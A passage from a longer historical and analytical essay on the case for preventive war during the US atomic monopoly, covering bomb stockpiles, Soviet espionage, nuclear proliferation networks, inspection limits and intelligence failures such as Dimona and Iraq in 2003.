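The National Security Council's war aims, which the Harmon committee reprinted, went far beyond damaging factories. They included ending Soviet control outside Russia's borders and preventing any government left on Russian territory from waging aggressive war or cutting its people off from the outside world. If a communist government survived anywhere in the country, the aim was to keep it from controlling enough industry to fight a rival Russian government on equal terms.

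Bombing alone could not have produced any of this. An occupying force would have had to enter the country, remove or disarm its government, and watch over mines, laboratories and factories for years, across about a sixth of the world's land. Germany had invaded with some three million troops in 1941 and failed to take Moscow. The Baruch Plan would have required similar access for its inspectors, though with Soviet consent. The American plans hardly dealt with this stage. Trojan's second phase was more bombing, partly to "police the areas damaged", and the committee found the plans for it too undeveloped to evaluate.

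The 2.7 million deaths Harmon estimated are therefore only a small part of W, the loss from the attack. The estimate covers one month of bombing and leaves out the fighting in Europe, the campaign to retake the continent and any invasion of the Soviet Union.

### Was the weakness a choice?

An advocate of early war can reply that the United States caused most of these weaknesses itself. In the summer of 1945 it had large armies in Europe and about 230 air groups, but demobilisation cut the air groups to 55 by 1947. If it had kept those forces and continued to build bombs with wartime urgency, it could have confronted an exhausted Soviet Union within a year or two. It might not have needed to destroy Soviet industry. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, and a dozen more bombs might have persuaded Stalin to accept inspection.

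Some documents support the first half of this argument. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs. They wanted 39 to hit the 15 most important Soviet cities, ten for enemy air bases within range of the United States, and ten for use near the battlefield. They assumed a success rate of 48 per cent, so they needed 123 bombs to deliver those 59. Attacking all 66 cities on their list would have taken 466. The same paper noted that the country had no approved programme for producing bombs, and it advised against relying heavily on the existing model, which was expensive and likely to become obsolete. The Truman administration then kept military spending low. By 1948 the president was limiting the annual military budget to about $15 billion, roughly half of what the services had asked for.

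Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the air force was asking for too many bombs. In his reply to the War Department study, he wrote that a city did not need to be totally destroyed to become useless, and that "Hiroshima no longer exists as a city" although part of it was still standing. If he was right, fewer bombs could have disabled the same cities.

But Washington could not simply have ordered a large arsenal, because technical problems held up production. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Norris, Cochran and Arkin) reports shortages of high-explosive castings and of the initiators that start the chain reaction. Acceptable new castings arrived only in April 1947. By the end of that year, new cores combining plutonium with the more plentiful enriched uranium made better use of the available material. Tests in April and May 1948 proved a further design that produced 75 per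 cent more explosive force from the same amount of material. The first mass-produced bomb followed in March 1949. Output rose from 4 bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949. This increase came before the rearmament of 1950, so better engineering must explain much of it. A laboratory still working at wartime pace might have solved these problems sooner, but these documents do not show how much sooner.

The stockpile did not reach the 1945 minimum until some time between mid-1948 and mid-1949, and the American monopoly ended in August 1949. Even if one halves the requirement to allow for Groves's objection, the United States had enough bombs only from the second half of 1948. It therefore had both a monopoly and an adequate arsenal for about a year at most, and for much of that time its crews could not reliably hit a city.

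There is less support for the idea that a few bombs would have forced the Soviet Union to accept terms. The best evidence is that Soviet leaders feared the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff "had their heads in their hands" and worried about what even ten or fifteen bombs could do to the main cities. In 1950 Stalin said that a few could destroy Moscow. These remarks show that Soviet leaders badly wanted to avoid an atomic war, but not that they would have surrendered in one. By 1945 they had fought through an invasion that killed far more people than Trojan would have. Japan is a poor comparison, because by August 1945 it had lost its navy and was facing invasion, whereas the Soviet Union had the strongest army in Europe.

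The military case for attacking was strongest in 1945 and 1946, while the United States was still mobilised, but that was also when there was least reason to expect a later war. The Soviet Union had just been an ally, and most of the events that later convinced people like Russell that war was coming had not yet happened.

### What threats achieved

If Russell's ultimatum frightened Moscow into giving way, the United States would not have to win an atomic war. Truman had a similar hope in May 1948, after hearing about that spring's bomb tests. David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Truman said there would be no question of another war if "Stalin and his boys" could see one of these bombs, according to an account published by CrimeReads.

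Avey finds that the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin careful. Soviet troops left Iran in the spring of 1946 after Iran took the matter to the United Nations. Stalin dropped his demands on Turkey when it resisted with American and British support, and he accepted Truman's refusal to give him an occupation zone in Japan. He was also cautious because the Soviet Union was recovering from a terrible war and did not want to fight another.

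The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from cutting the land routes to West Berlin on 24 June 1948. The Western powers were about to create a West German state, which he saw as a serious threat, and he hoped to force them either to negotiate over Germany or to leave the city. He took care not to start a war. His forces began with minor harassment of trains and aircraft before closing the routes, and they made no preparations for a wider campaign. They never seriously interfered with the airlift, though they might have crippled it without firing a shot by jamming Western radar. Soviet officials also continued to help manage air traffic into the city. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers.

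The one atomic threat the United States attempted during the Berlin crisis seems to have made no difference. In July 1948 it announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. None of them could carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew this. Avey adds that Soviet leaders learned nothing new from the deployment, because they already expected the Americans to use atomic weapons if war broke out.

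Avey acknowledges that he has no document showing that Stalin considered the bomb when making a particular decision about Berlin. He relies instead on Soviet leaders' general views and on how well their behaviour fits his theory. He argues that a state without nuclear weapons can challenge one that has them if it keeps the danger to its opponent small enough that the drawbacks of a nuclear attack outweigh the benefits. A strong challenger has to be especially careful because it could do the most harm.

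Threats did less to make Moscow cooperate. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that unless he stopped stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb "out of my hip pocket". Molotov took a hard line at the meeting to show that the bomb did not intimidate his government. The historian David Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise because it feared looking weak.

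Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state force concessions from one that has none. Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between non-nuclear states. These totals alone are weak evidence, because nuclear states are also unusually active military powers. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal find that nuclear states usually prevail in crises with non-nuclear opponents, and do so quickly. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser argue that nuclear weapons are much better for defending what a state has than for making others give something up.

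Even if Beardsley and Asal are right, Russell's ultimatum would have been a hard test. In Berlin, Stalin only had to end the blockade and accept the situation that had existed before it, whereas the ultimatum would have required him to accept the Baruch Plan. The small size of the American arsenal would also have weakened the threat. Soviet spies had learned roughly how many bombs there were, and Stalin took the small number as a reason to think the Americans would not suddenly attack. He had told his scientists after Hiroshima that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us", so a more frightening threat would have given him more reason to finish it.

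## How bomb-making knowledge spreads and how long a monopoly lasts

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Anyone who wanted to attack it before then had to assume that the United States could keep its monopoly after such a war. How the Soviet Union and later other states got the bomb makes that assumption doubtful.

### What Soviet physicists already knew

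German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and physicists in several countries soon asked whether it could produce an explosion. Early in the war Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much uranium a chain reaction needs. He and Otto Frisch used it in a secret 1940 memorandum, which showed that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton in Leningrad started from the same published paper and reached a similar result in 1941, before Moscow had any intelligence on the subject. The historian David Holloway, who tells this story in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, thinks Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without spies, though more slowly.

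The secrecy around American nuclear research was itself a clue that a project existed. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

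Stalin approved a research project that September, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. It stayed small for three years, partly because Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that his own spies' reports were a trap. Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority only after Hiroshima. By using the bomb, the United States had also revealed that one could work. A CIA study of why the agency's analysts failed to foresee the Soviet test mentions the "incalculable advantage" of knowing this for certain.

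### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, was the most valuable spy. He worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says he handed over extensive written data on both. In June 1945 he described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviet Union copied that design for its first test. He also passed on facts about plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no plutonium.

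Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, separately described the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents, which gave Moscow an account to compare with Fuchs's. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, sketched parts he had helped make. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave a Soviet officer small samples of uranium and a general report.

The American government did not know how much it had lost. The committee's list of people known to have betrayed atomic secrets does not include Hall. Another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

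The stolen information mostly helped Soviet scientists avoid wrong turns. The United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant before finding that gaseous diffusion was the best, and Fuchs knew that process well. But Khariton's group still had to check everything, because it could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable. Even with Fuchs's data on gaseous diffusion, the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

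### Uranium and the pace of the project

Most of the dates below come from Holloway's interview and the review of his book.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | A British report that a bomb is feasible reaches Moscow, which does nothing |
| September 1942 | Stalin approves a research project |
| June 1945 | Fuchs describes the plutonium bomb |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin orders a crash programme |
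| December 1946 | An experimental reactor starts |
| June 1948 | The first plutonium production reactor starts |
| 29 August 1949 | First test |
| November and December 1949 | Enough plutonium for a second and then a third bomb |

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. General Groves had been trying to keep the Soviets from getting any. On his orders, bombers had attacked the plant near Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project, and American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

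His attempt failed because uranium is fairly easy to find once a government looks for it. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved him a year on his first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Prisoners did much of the mining and construction.

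The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 20 months after the target date set in 1946, Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Its government thought the project was late, although Americans thought it had been remarkably quick.

### How much time spying saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo together had sped it up by 18 months or more. It counted Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled east in 1950, without proof that he had spied. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, says the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which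 implies that intelligence saved roughly one and a half to three years.

These estimates agree fairly well, but Dean and the committee had no access to Soviet records. The uranium shortage is a reason to prefer the lower figures, since a finished design was useless until the reactors had made enough plutonium.

Spying mattered a good deal to the case for attacking, because without it the United States might have had both a monopoly and an adequate arsenal for about three years instead of about one. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some scientists may have spied to prevent a Western preventive war, and Hall said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly. If so, fear of what the United States might do with its monopoly helped to shorten it.

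Better security would only have delayed the Soviet bomb. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had good reason to stress the damage done by spies, accepted that the Soviet Union might have broken the American monopoly without their help.

### Partners and allies

Every country that has built nuclear weapons, including the United States, had important technical help from abroad, according to Fitzpatrick (2007) in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*. British scientists sent Washington their report on the feasibility of a bomb in the summer of 1941, before President Roosevelt agreed to pursue one.

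Britain joined the American project as a junior partner in 1943. Congress cut off most cooperation in 1946, but the British scientists took their experience home, and Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. French scientists had worked in the wartime laboratory in Canada, and some later helped build France's nuclear programme, which tested a bomb in 1960. Much of what British and French scientists knew came from their own work, and neither country needed to steal anything to get started.

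China's nuclear knowledge came from several countries. The physicist Qian Sanqiang trained in Paris for more than a decade before returning to Beijing in 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviet Union then helped, and *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) attributes this more to Nikita Khrushchev's political needs than to China's defence. Khrushchev offered civilian nuclear aid in 1954, when he was competing for power in Moscow and wanted Mao Zedong's support. He added help with weapons in 1957, after Mao backed him against rivals who had tried to remove him.

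Moscow told its specialists to discuss only a 1951 bomb design with the Chinese, and some were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. In 1958 China shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to worry about what Mao would do with a bomb. Soviet officials had already loaded a teaching model of an atomic bomb onto a guarded train, but Khrushchev never let it leave. The last Soviet nuclear advisers went home by August 1960.

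China tested its bomb in October 1964 anyway. Shen and Xia think the withdrawal slowed the programme considerably but may have made Mao more determined. How much time the earlier aid had saved is less clear. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects a Soviet claim that the aid saved at least 15 years. That claim is hard to believe because it would mean China could not have tested a bomb on its own before 1979.

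### Civilian exports and the Khan network

In December 1953, while his government was still debating preventive war, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, trained thousands of foreign scientists. Other suppliers exported reactors, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes.

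Libya did something similar on a tiny scale. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), an IAEA report on Libya's past nuclear work, describes a Soviet-supplied research reactor near Tripoli. Between 1984 and 1990, Libyan scientists irradiated several dozen small pieces of uranium there and separated a little plutonium from some of them, without telling the inspectors.

Libya's main hope was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had brought stolen centrifuge technology home from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The Independent Institute reports that Pakistan could make nuclear weapons about ten years later. Khan built a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's programme, then used it to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Fitzpatrick counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen who did business with him. The Pakistani state authorised and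 paid for his purchases for its own programme, but the later sales to Libya were almost entirely private.

The IAEA traced the network's supplies for Libya to 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Bombing could not have shut down such a network, because most of the suppliers worked in friendly countries, often for ordinary engineering firms. Stopping them was a job for police, customs officers and intelligence services. Fitzpatrick writes that even after the network was exposed in 2003 and 2004, only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to it were in prison.

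Libya still came nowhere near a bomb. It first discussed centrifuges with Khan in 1984 and eventually ordered 10,000 of an advanced type, but the parts that arrived did not include the rotating ones. By the time it gave up the programme in December 2003, it had produced no enriched uranium. It had received documents on weapon design, but the IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked from them. Fitzpatrick suggested in 2007 that Libya could possibly have had a bomb by then if it had carried on, but the IAEA's findings make that seem unlikely.

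Some states may not need a supplier like A.Q. Khan. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and that most countries' technical skills have kept improving since. He counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Libya is an exception. A foreign expert worked with its technicians for about a decade, until 1992, but they never got a centrifuge to run. Even with centrifuge designs, a country needs competent engineers and a government that can organise them.

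### What a victor could take away

A state that wins a preventive war can seize or destroy some of what a nuclear programme depends on, but not all of it.

| What has spread | How it spreads | What a victor could do |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge that a bomb works | The attacks on Japan in 1945 | Nothing |
| Designs and data | Spying, publication, sale | Seize the copies it finds |
| Skilled people | Training, emigration, joint projects | Employ, watch or imprison them |
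| Uranium ore | Mining in many countries | Guard or buy up the mines |
| Reactors and enrichment plants | Export or local construction | Inspect, dismantle or bomb them |
| Fissile material | Production in those plants | Count it and remove it, if it can find it |

Seizing documents has become less useful over time. Much of what Khan's network sold, including information on weapon design, existed in electronic form, so the IAEA could not tell from the documents Libya surrendered who else had copies.

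Controls on plants and fissile material can work because both are hard to replace. The time needed to replace them depends on the knowledge that survives. The Soviet Union went from the start of its crash programme to a working production reactor in under three years, although it began without a reliable source of uranium. If American bombers had destroyed that reactor in 1948 but spared the mines and scientists, building a second one would probably have taken no longer. In the earlier example, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war over 50 years, a three-year delay removes only about 5 per cent of the total risk.

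### One rival after another

Suppose instead that the United States had defeated and occupied the Soviet Union and permanently ended its weapons programme. It would still have had to watch other countries. If six other states each had a 3 per cent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, each would have a 46 per cent chance of starting one within 20 years (1 − 0.97²⁰). On average, about 2.7 of the six would start one, and stopping each programme would require a new threat, inspection regime or war.

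In the last column below, the victor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each programme, and a state it stops does not try again.

| Yearly chance per state | Programmes started in 20 years | Chance of at least one | Chance that the victor stops them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 70% | 80% |
| 3% | 2.7 | 97% | 56% |
| 6% | 4.3 | Over 99% | 40% |

The 3 per cent figure is invented, but not obviously too high. Britain, France and China all tested bombs within 20 years of Hiroshima, and Israel probably had one by about 1967. But some of these countries armed partly because of the Cold War, and they might have felt less need for a bomb if the Soviet Union had been defeated.

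The calculation also assumes that neither the first war nor the other states' decisions would affect each of the six states' chance of starting a programme. The Soviet Union's defeat might frighten them out of trying, and if that halved their yearly chance to 1.5 per cent, about 1.6 programmes would still start. It might equally convince them that only a bomb could protect them from the United States, and if that doubled the chance to 6 per cent, about 4.3 would start.

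In the expected-value calculation, later programmes by other states reduce *q*, the share of the danger that a successful attack removes. Each further war also does its own harm, *W*.

### Inspecting the whole world

A defender of the attack could reply that the United States, after beating its only serious rival, need not have waited for new programmes to begin. It could have demanded that every country admit inspectors to any site, a power the IAEA has never had. The inspectors could have concentrated on uranium, reactors and enrichment plants rather than trying to control knowledge. Around 1950 this might have worked quite well, because enrichment plants were enormous and small centrifuges were still years away. Such a system could plausibly have preserved the monopoly into the 1960s, when centrifuges would have made the inspectors' work much harder.

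But the countries most likely to build the next bombs included America's friends. Britain, which had helped build the first bomb only a few years earlier, and France would have had to abandon their projects and open their laboratories to American inspectors. Belgium would have had to accept permanent control over the mines in the Congo that had supplied the wartime project. Sweden and Switzerland, neutral in the Second World War, would have had to admit American inspectors after another war they had not joined. If any of them refused, the United States would have had to attack a friendly or neutral country or allow an exception, which others would then have demanded too.

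The system would also have had to last indefinitely, under one American president after another. The United States demobilised so quickly after 1945 that the public seemed unlikely to pay for policing the world for decades. The inspectors would have been another source of leaks, since people who can recognise a secret weapons programme know a good deal about how to run one.

Even willing governments are hard to inspect fully. After 2003 Libya gave the IAEA prompt access to sites, documents and people, beyond what its agreements required. Nearly five years later the agency was satisfied that no declared material had gone missing, but it could not reconstruct parts of a secret programme that had run for two decades. Inspectors would have had far less help under threat of war.

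Most countries later accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without a war. In the Baruch Plan, the United States had at least promised other governments that it would give up its own bombs in return. A victor determined to keep its monopoly could not have made that offer, and it would have been threatening some of the countries whose airfields it had needed to win the war.

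## What an attacker can know about a hidden programme

A government planning an attack usually has much less information than the IAEA had in Libya. It needs to know whether its rival has a weapons programme, how close the programme is to a bomb, and where its parts are. If there is no programme, the attack kills people without preventing a bomb. If the government misjudges how close the programme is, it attacks needlessly early or too late, and if it has the wrong locations, it misses important parts of the programme.

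| Source | Is there a programme? | How close is it? | Where is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Show large plants, but not what they are for | Show construction, but not work indoors | Good for surface sites, poor for small or buried ones |
| Agents and defectors | Can report a government's purpose, but may be mistaken or lying | Can report schedules and setbacks | Can name sites |
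| Intercepted letters, messages and cargo | Reveal unusual purchases and movements of specialists | Quantities indicate scale | Postmarks and shipping papers give destinations |
| Air sampling | Detects a test, or traces from a plant nearby | Proves that a bomb works, after it has exploded | Gives only a rough area for a distant test |
| Inspectors | Can find traces of nuclear work where they can go | Can measure the material they are shown | Know only the sites they can reach |

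### Whether there is a programme

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in about 1958. The United States learned of it in the summer of 1960, when an employee of an American company told diplomats in Tel Aviv what he had heard from an Israeli oil executive. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) lists the clues that Washington had missed. In April 1958 the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor, and American analysts assumed he meant a small one that the United States was supplying. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American official that they were selling Israel heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. The memorandum reporting this went no higher than the middle ranks of the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission. When the American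 ambassador asked about the building site during a helicopter flight in September 1960, his Israeli host told him it was a textile plant.

By December 1960 the CIA had concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the Dimona site. An American intelligence committee had gone further on 2 December, reporting that Dimona would also include a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. The committee was right, but Burr and Cohen (2024) write in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that every later estimate they know of treated the matter as unsettled until the late 1960s, and they have not found out why.

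American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) describe how the staff spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site. Israel had finished a six-level underground separation plant there by 1965 and was producing plutonium in it by 1966, yet the visitors of 1965, 1966 and 1967 all reported no sign of weapons work. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the plant was finished or nearly so and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. A team that visited in April nevertheless reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. Within about six weeks, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel had secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices, a story that became public only in 2017.

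Inspectors can learn more if they arrive unannounced and take samples. The IAEA carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003 (United Nations, 2003). Its staff collected air samples every week and tested water, sediment and plants. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that intrusive inspections could establish whether a country had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation (UN News, *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*, 2003). He was right about Iraq, but finding nothing is still weaker evidence than finding something, because inspectors can sample only the places they visit.

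Satellites are less useful for judging intentions. American satellites photographed India's nuclear sites in the 1960s, but the pictures could not show whether India would build a bomb, which its own government had not yet decided.

### How close it is

American officials never doubted that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but they misjudged when it would have one. The sources for the forecasts below are War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* for Groves and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) for the CIA.

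| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Leslie Groves | In about 20 years |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the last of these forecasts. On 9 September the CIA's director gave President Truman a report of unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific, which listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, Burr writes. Air sampling had worked very well, but it could only reveal a bomb that already existed. On 20 September, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, according to the National Security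 Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents.

The CIA had better evidence than it used. From late 1946 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The informant later supplied shipping papers showing that the calcium was going to a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow.

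The analysts worked this out and then set it aside, because pre-war geological surveys showed that the Soviet Union had far too little ore. They trusted the surveys because they looked like hard science. But prospectors had since found more uranium, and the calcium was evidence of that. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, were not used to relying on informants. The historian Vince Houghton blames organisation instead. As Jackson explains in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence on the German bomb project succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, while nobody had similar control over intelligence on the Soviet project. Either explanation could account for why the analysts discounted the Bitterfeld reports.

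Accurate reports misled the analysts too. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available from Atomic Archive, reported that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was seriously worried by the lack of progress. But the project was late only by Moscow's own ambitious schedule. A document published by the National Security Archive shows that in July 1949 the analysts had signs that the Soviet Union had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. They warned that they might be misreading the evidence, or that the plant might have nothing to extract yet, but by then a Soviet production reactor had been running for a year.

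### Where its parts are

To bomb a programme, an attacker must know where each important building is and roughly what happens inside it. American intelligence found parts of the Soviet programme by tracking people. In 1946 a German physicist, Adolf Krebs, went to the Soviet Union for a job interview and was allowed home. He walked into western Berlin and described the uranium plant at Elektrostal and the laboratories at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Other German scientists wrote to their families, and the postmarks and shared box numbers on their letters helped show where they worked.

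This told the CIA where some of the Germans were, but the reactors and the weapons laboratory were Soviet-run and deep inside the country. That helps explain why the Harmon committee found no Soviet atomic sites to target. In Israel, by contrast, the Americans knew exactly where Dimona was from late 1960, but they did not find its underground separation plant even when they walked around the site.

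### Iraq in 2003

American intelligence badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and its analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. In October 2002 most of the agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. They had "moderate confidence" in this. The *Case Study* published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel, reviews the evidence.

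Most of the American evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before the 2003 war concerned aluminium tubes. In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong alloy, and it obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were much better suited to rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA dismissed the rocket explanation as a probable cover story.

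The agencies also pointed to Iraq's purchases of magnets and machine tools, its efforts to keep nuclear scientists together, and a report that Niger planned to send it up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The magnets and machine tools also had ordinary uses, and the report about Niger rested on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main conclusion, but the agreement among the agencies was weaker than it looked. The Energy Department rejected the case based on the tubes but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of the uranium report, which no other agency gave much weight.

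ElBaradei told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived programme. The chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take months rather than years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined ever since. It concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets. The specifications had seemed too strict for rockets, but Iraqi engineers had tightened them partly to improve accuracy and partly because they feared blame for faulty parts. The group's summary, *Regime Strategic Intent*, adds that Saddam wanted to keep his scientists' knowledge, and that senior officials assumed he would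 resume the programme once UN sanctions ended. Supporters of the invasion could fairly say that the danger had not disappeared for good, but the evidence supported continuing the inspections and sanctions that had held the programme back.

The WMD Commission considered analysts' suspicion of Iraq reasonable but blamed them for turning it into a presumption, so that they took contrary evidence as further proof of Iraqi deceit. It said they had "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved". In Debs and Monteiro's model, a mistaken attack can be a reasonable gamble, but the attacker interprets the evidence it sees correctly, whereas American analysts did not.

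### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The size of the change depends on how likely the belief was beforehand and how much more often the evidence appears when the belief is true than when it is false.

Take 100 states under suspicion, of which 20 have a weapons programme. Intelligence flags 80 per cent of the states that have one, which is 16. It also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 80 that do not, which is another 16. Of the 32 flagged states, half are innocent. In symbols, the chance that a flagged state has a programme is

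(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

The intelligence in this example is right about 80 of the 100 states. A government told that its agencies were right 80 per cent of the time might easily assume that a flagged state was 80 per cent likely to be guilty.

| Real programmes flagged | Innocent states flagged | Guilty states among those flagged | Innocent states among those flagged | Innocent share |
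|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 19 | 16 | 46% |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 4 | 17% |

Cutting false alarms greatly reduces the share of flagged states that are innocent, but catching more of the real programmes hardly changes it. An agency under pressure never to miss another programme, as the American agencies were after 1991, is likely to accept more false alarms.

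A second source helps if it is independent of the first. If two such sources, each as good as the one in the example, both flag a state, the chance that it has a programme rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the second source only repeats the first, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The WMD Commission found that frequent reports to the president on Iraq gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. But requiring two warnings means missing more real programmes, since only 64 per cent of them would be flagged by both sources.

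The rule also explains the analysts' mistake about the tubes. They concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but they also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to buy them if it was only making rockets. If the purchase was about equally likely with or without a centrifuge programme, it should not have changed their estimate.

Inspections that find nothing should lower an analyst's estimate of the probability that a programme exists, even if the analyst starts out nearly certain. If the initial estimate is 90 per cent, a negative report from a source as good as the one above should lower it to 69 per cent, and a second, independent negative report should lower it to 36. An analyst who treats every negative report as a sign of good concealment will never lower the estimate.

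False alarms weaken the case for attacking. In the earlier example of expected losses, the most favourable attack averted 85 million deaths and caused 20 million. If there is an even chance that the target has no programme and would not have built a bomb, the attack averts only about 42 million deaths on average. If 5 per cent of suspected states have programmes, a flagged state is 17 per cent likely to have one, and the attack averts about 15 million deaths on average, fewer than the 20 million it causes.

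### How often the agencies have been right

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2021) checked close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether certain countries wanted the bomb. Nearly 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. The predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons are the closest to the flags in the example. His *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows that only 44 per cent of these were right in 1957 and 1958, but 84 per cent were from 1960 to 1966.

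Miller credits the improvement to learning from early mistakes. New spy satellites do not explain it well, because they mostly photographed countries other than those where forecasts improved. Many of the countries with improved forecasts were open societies friendly to the United States, such as Canada and Sweden, and assessments of Israel got worse. The later success rate therefore probably overstates how accurate forecasts would be for a hostile state that is hiding its work.

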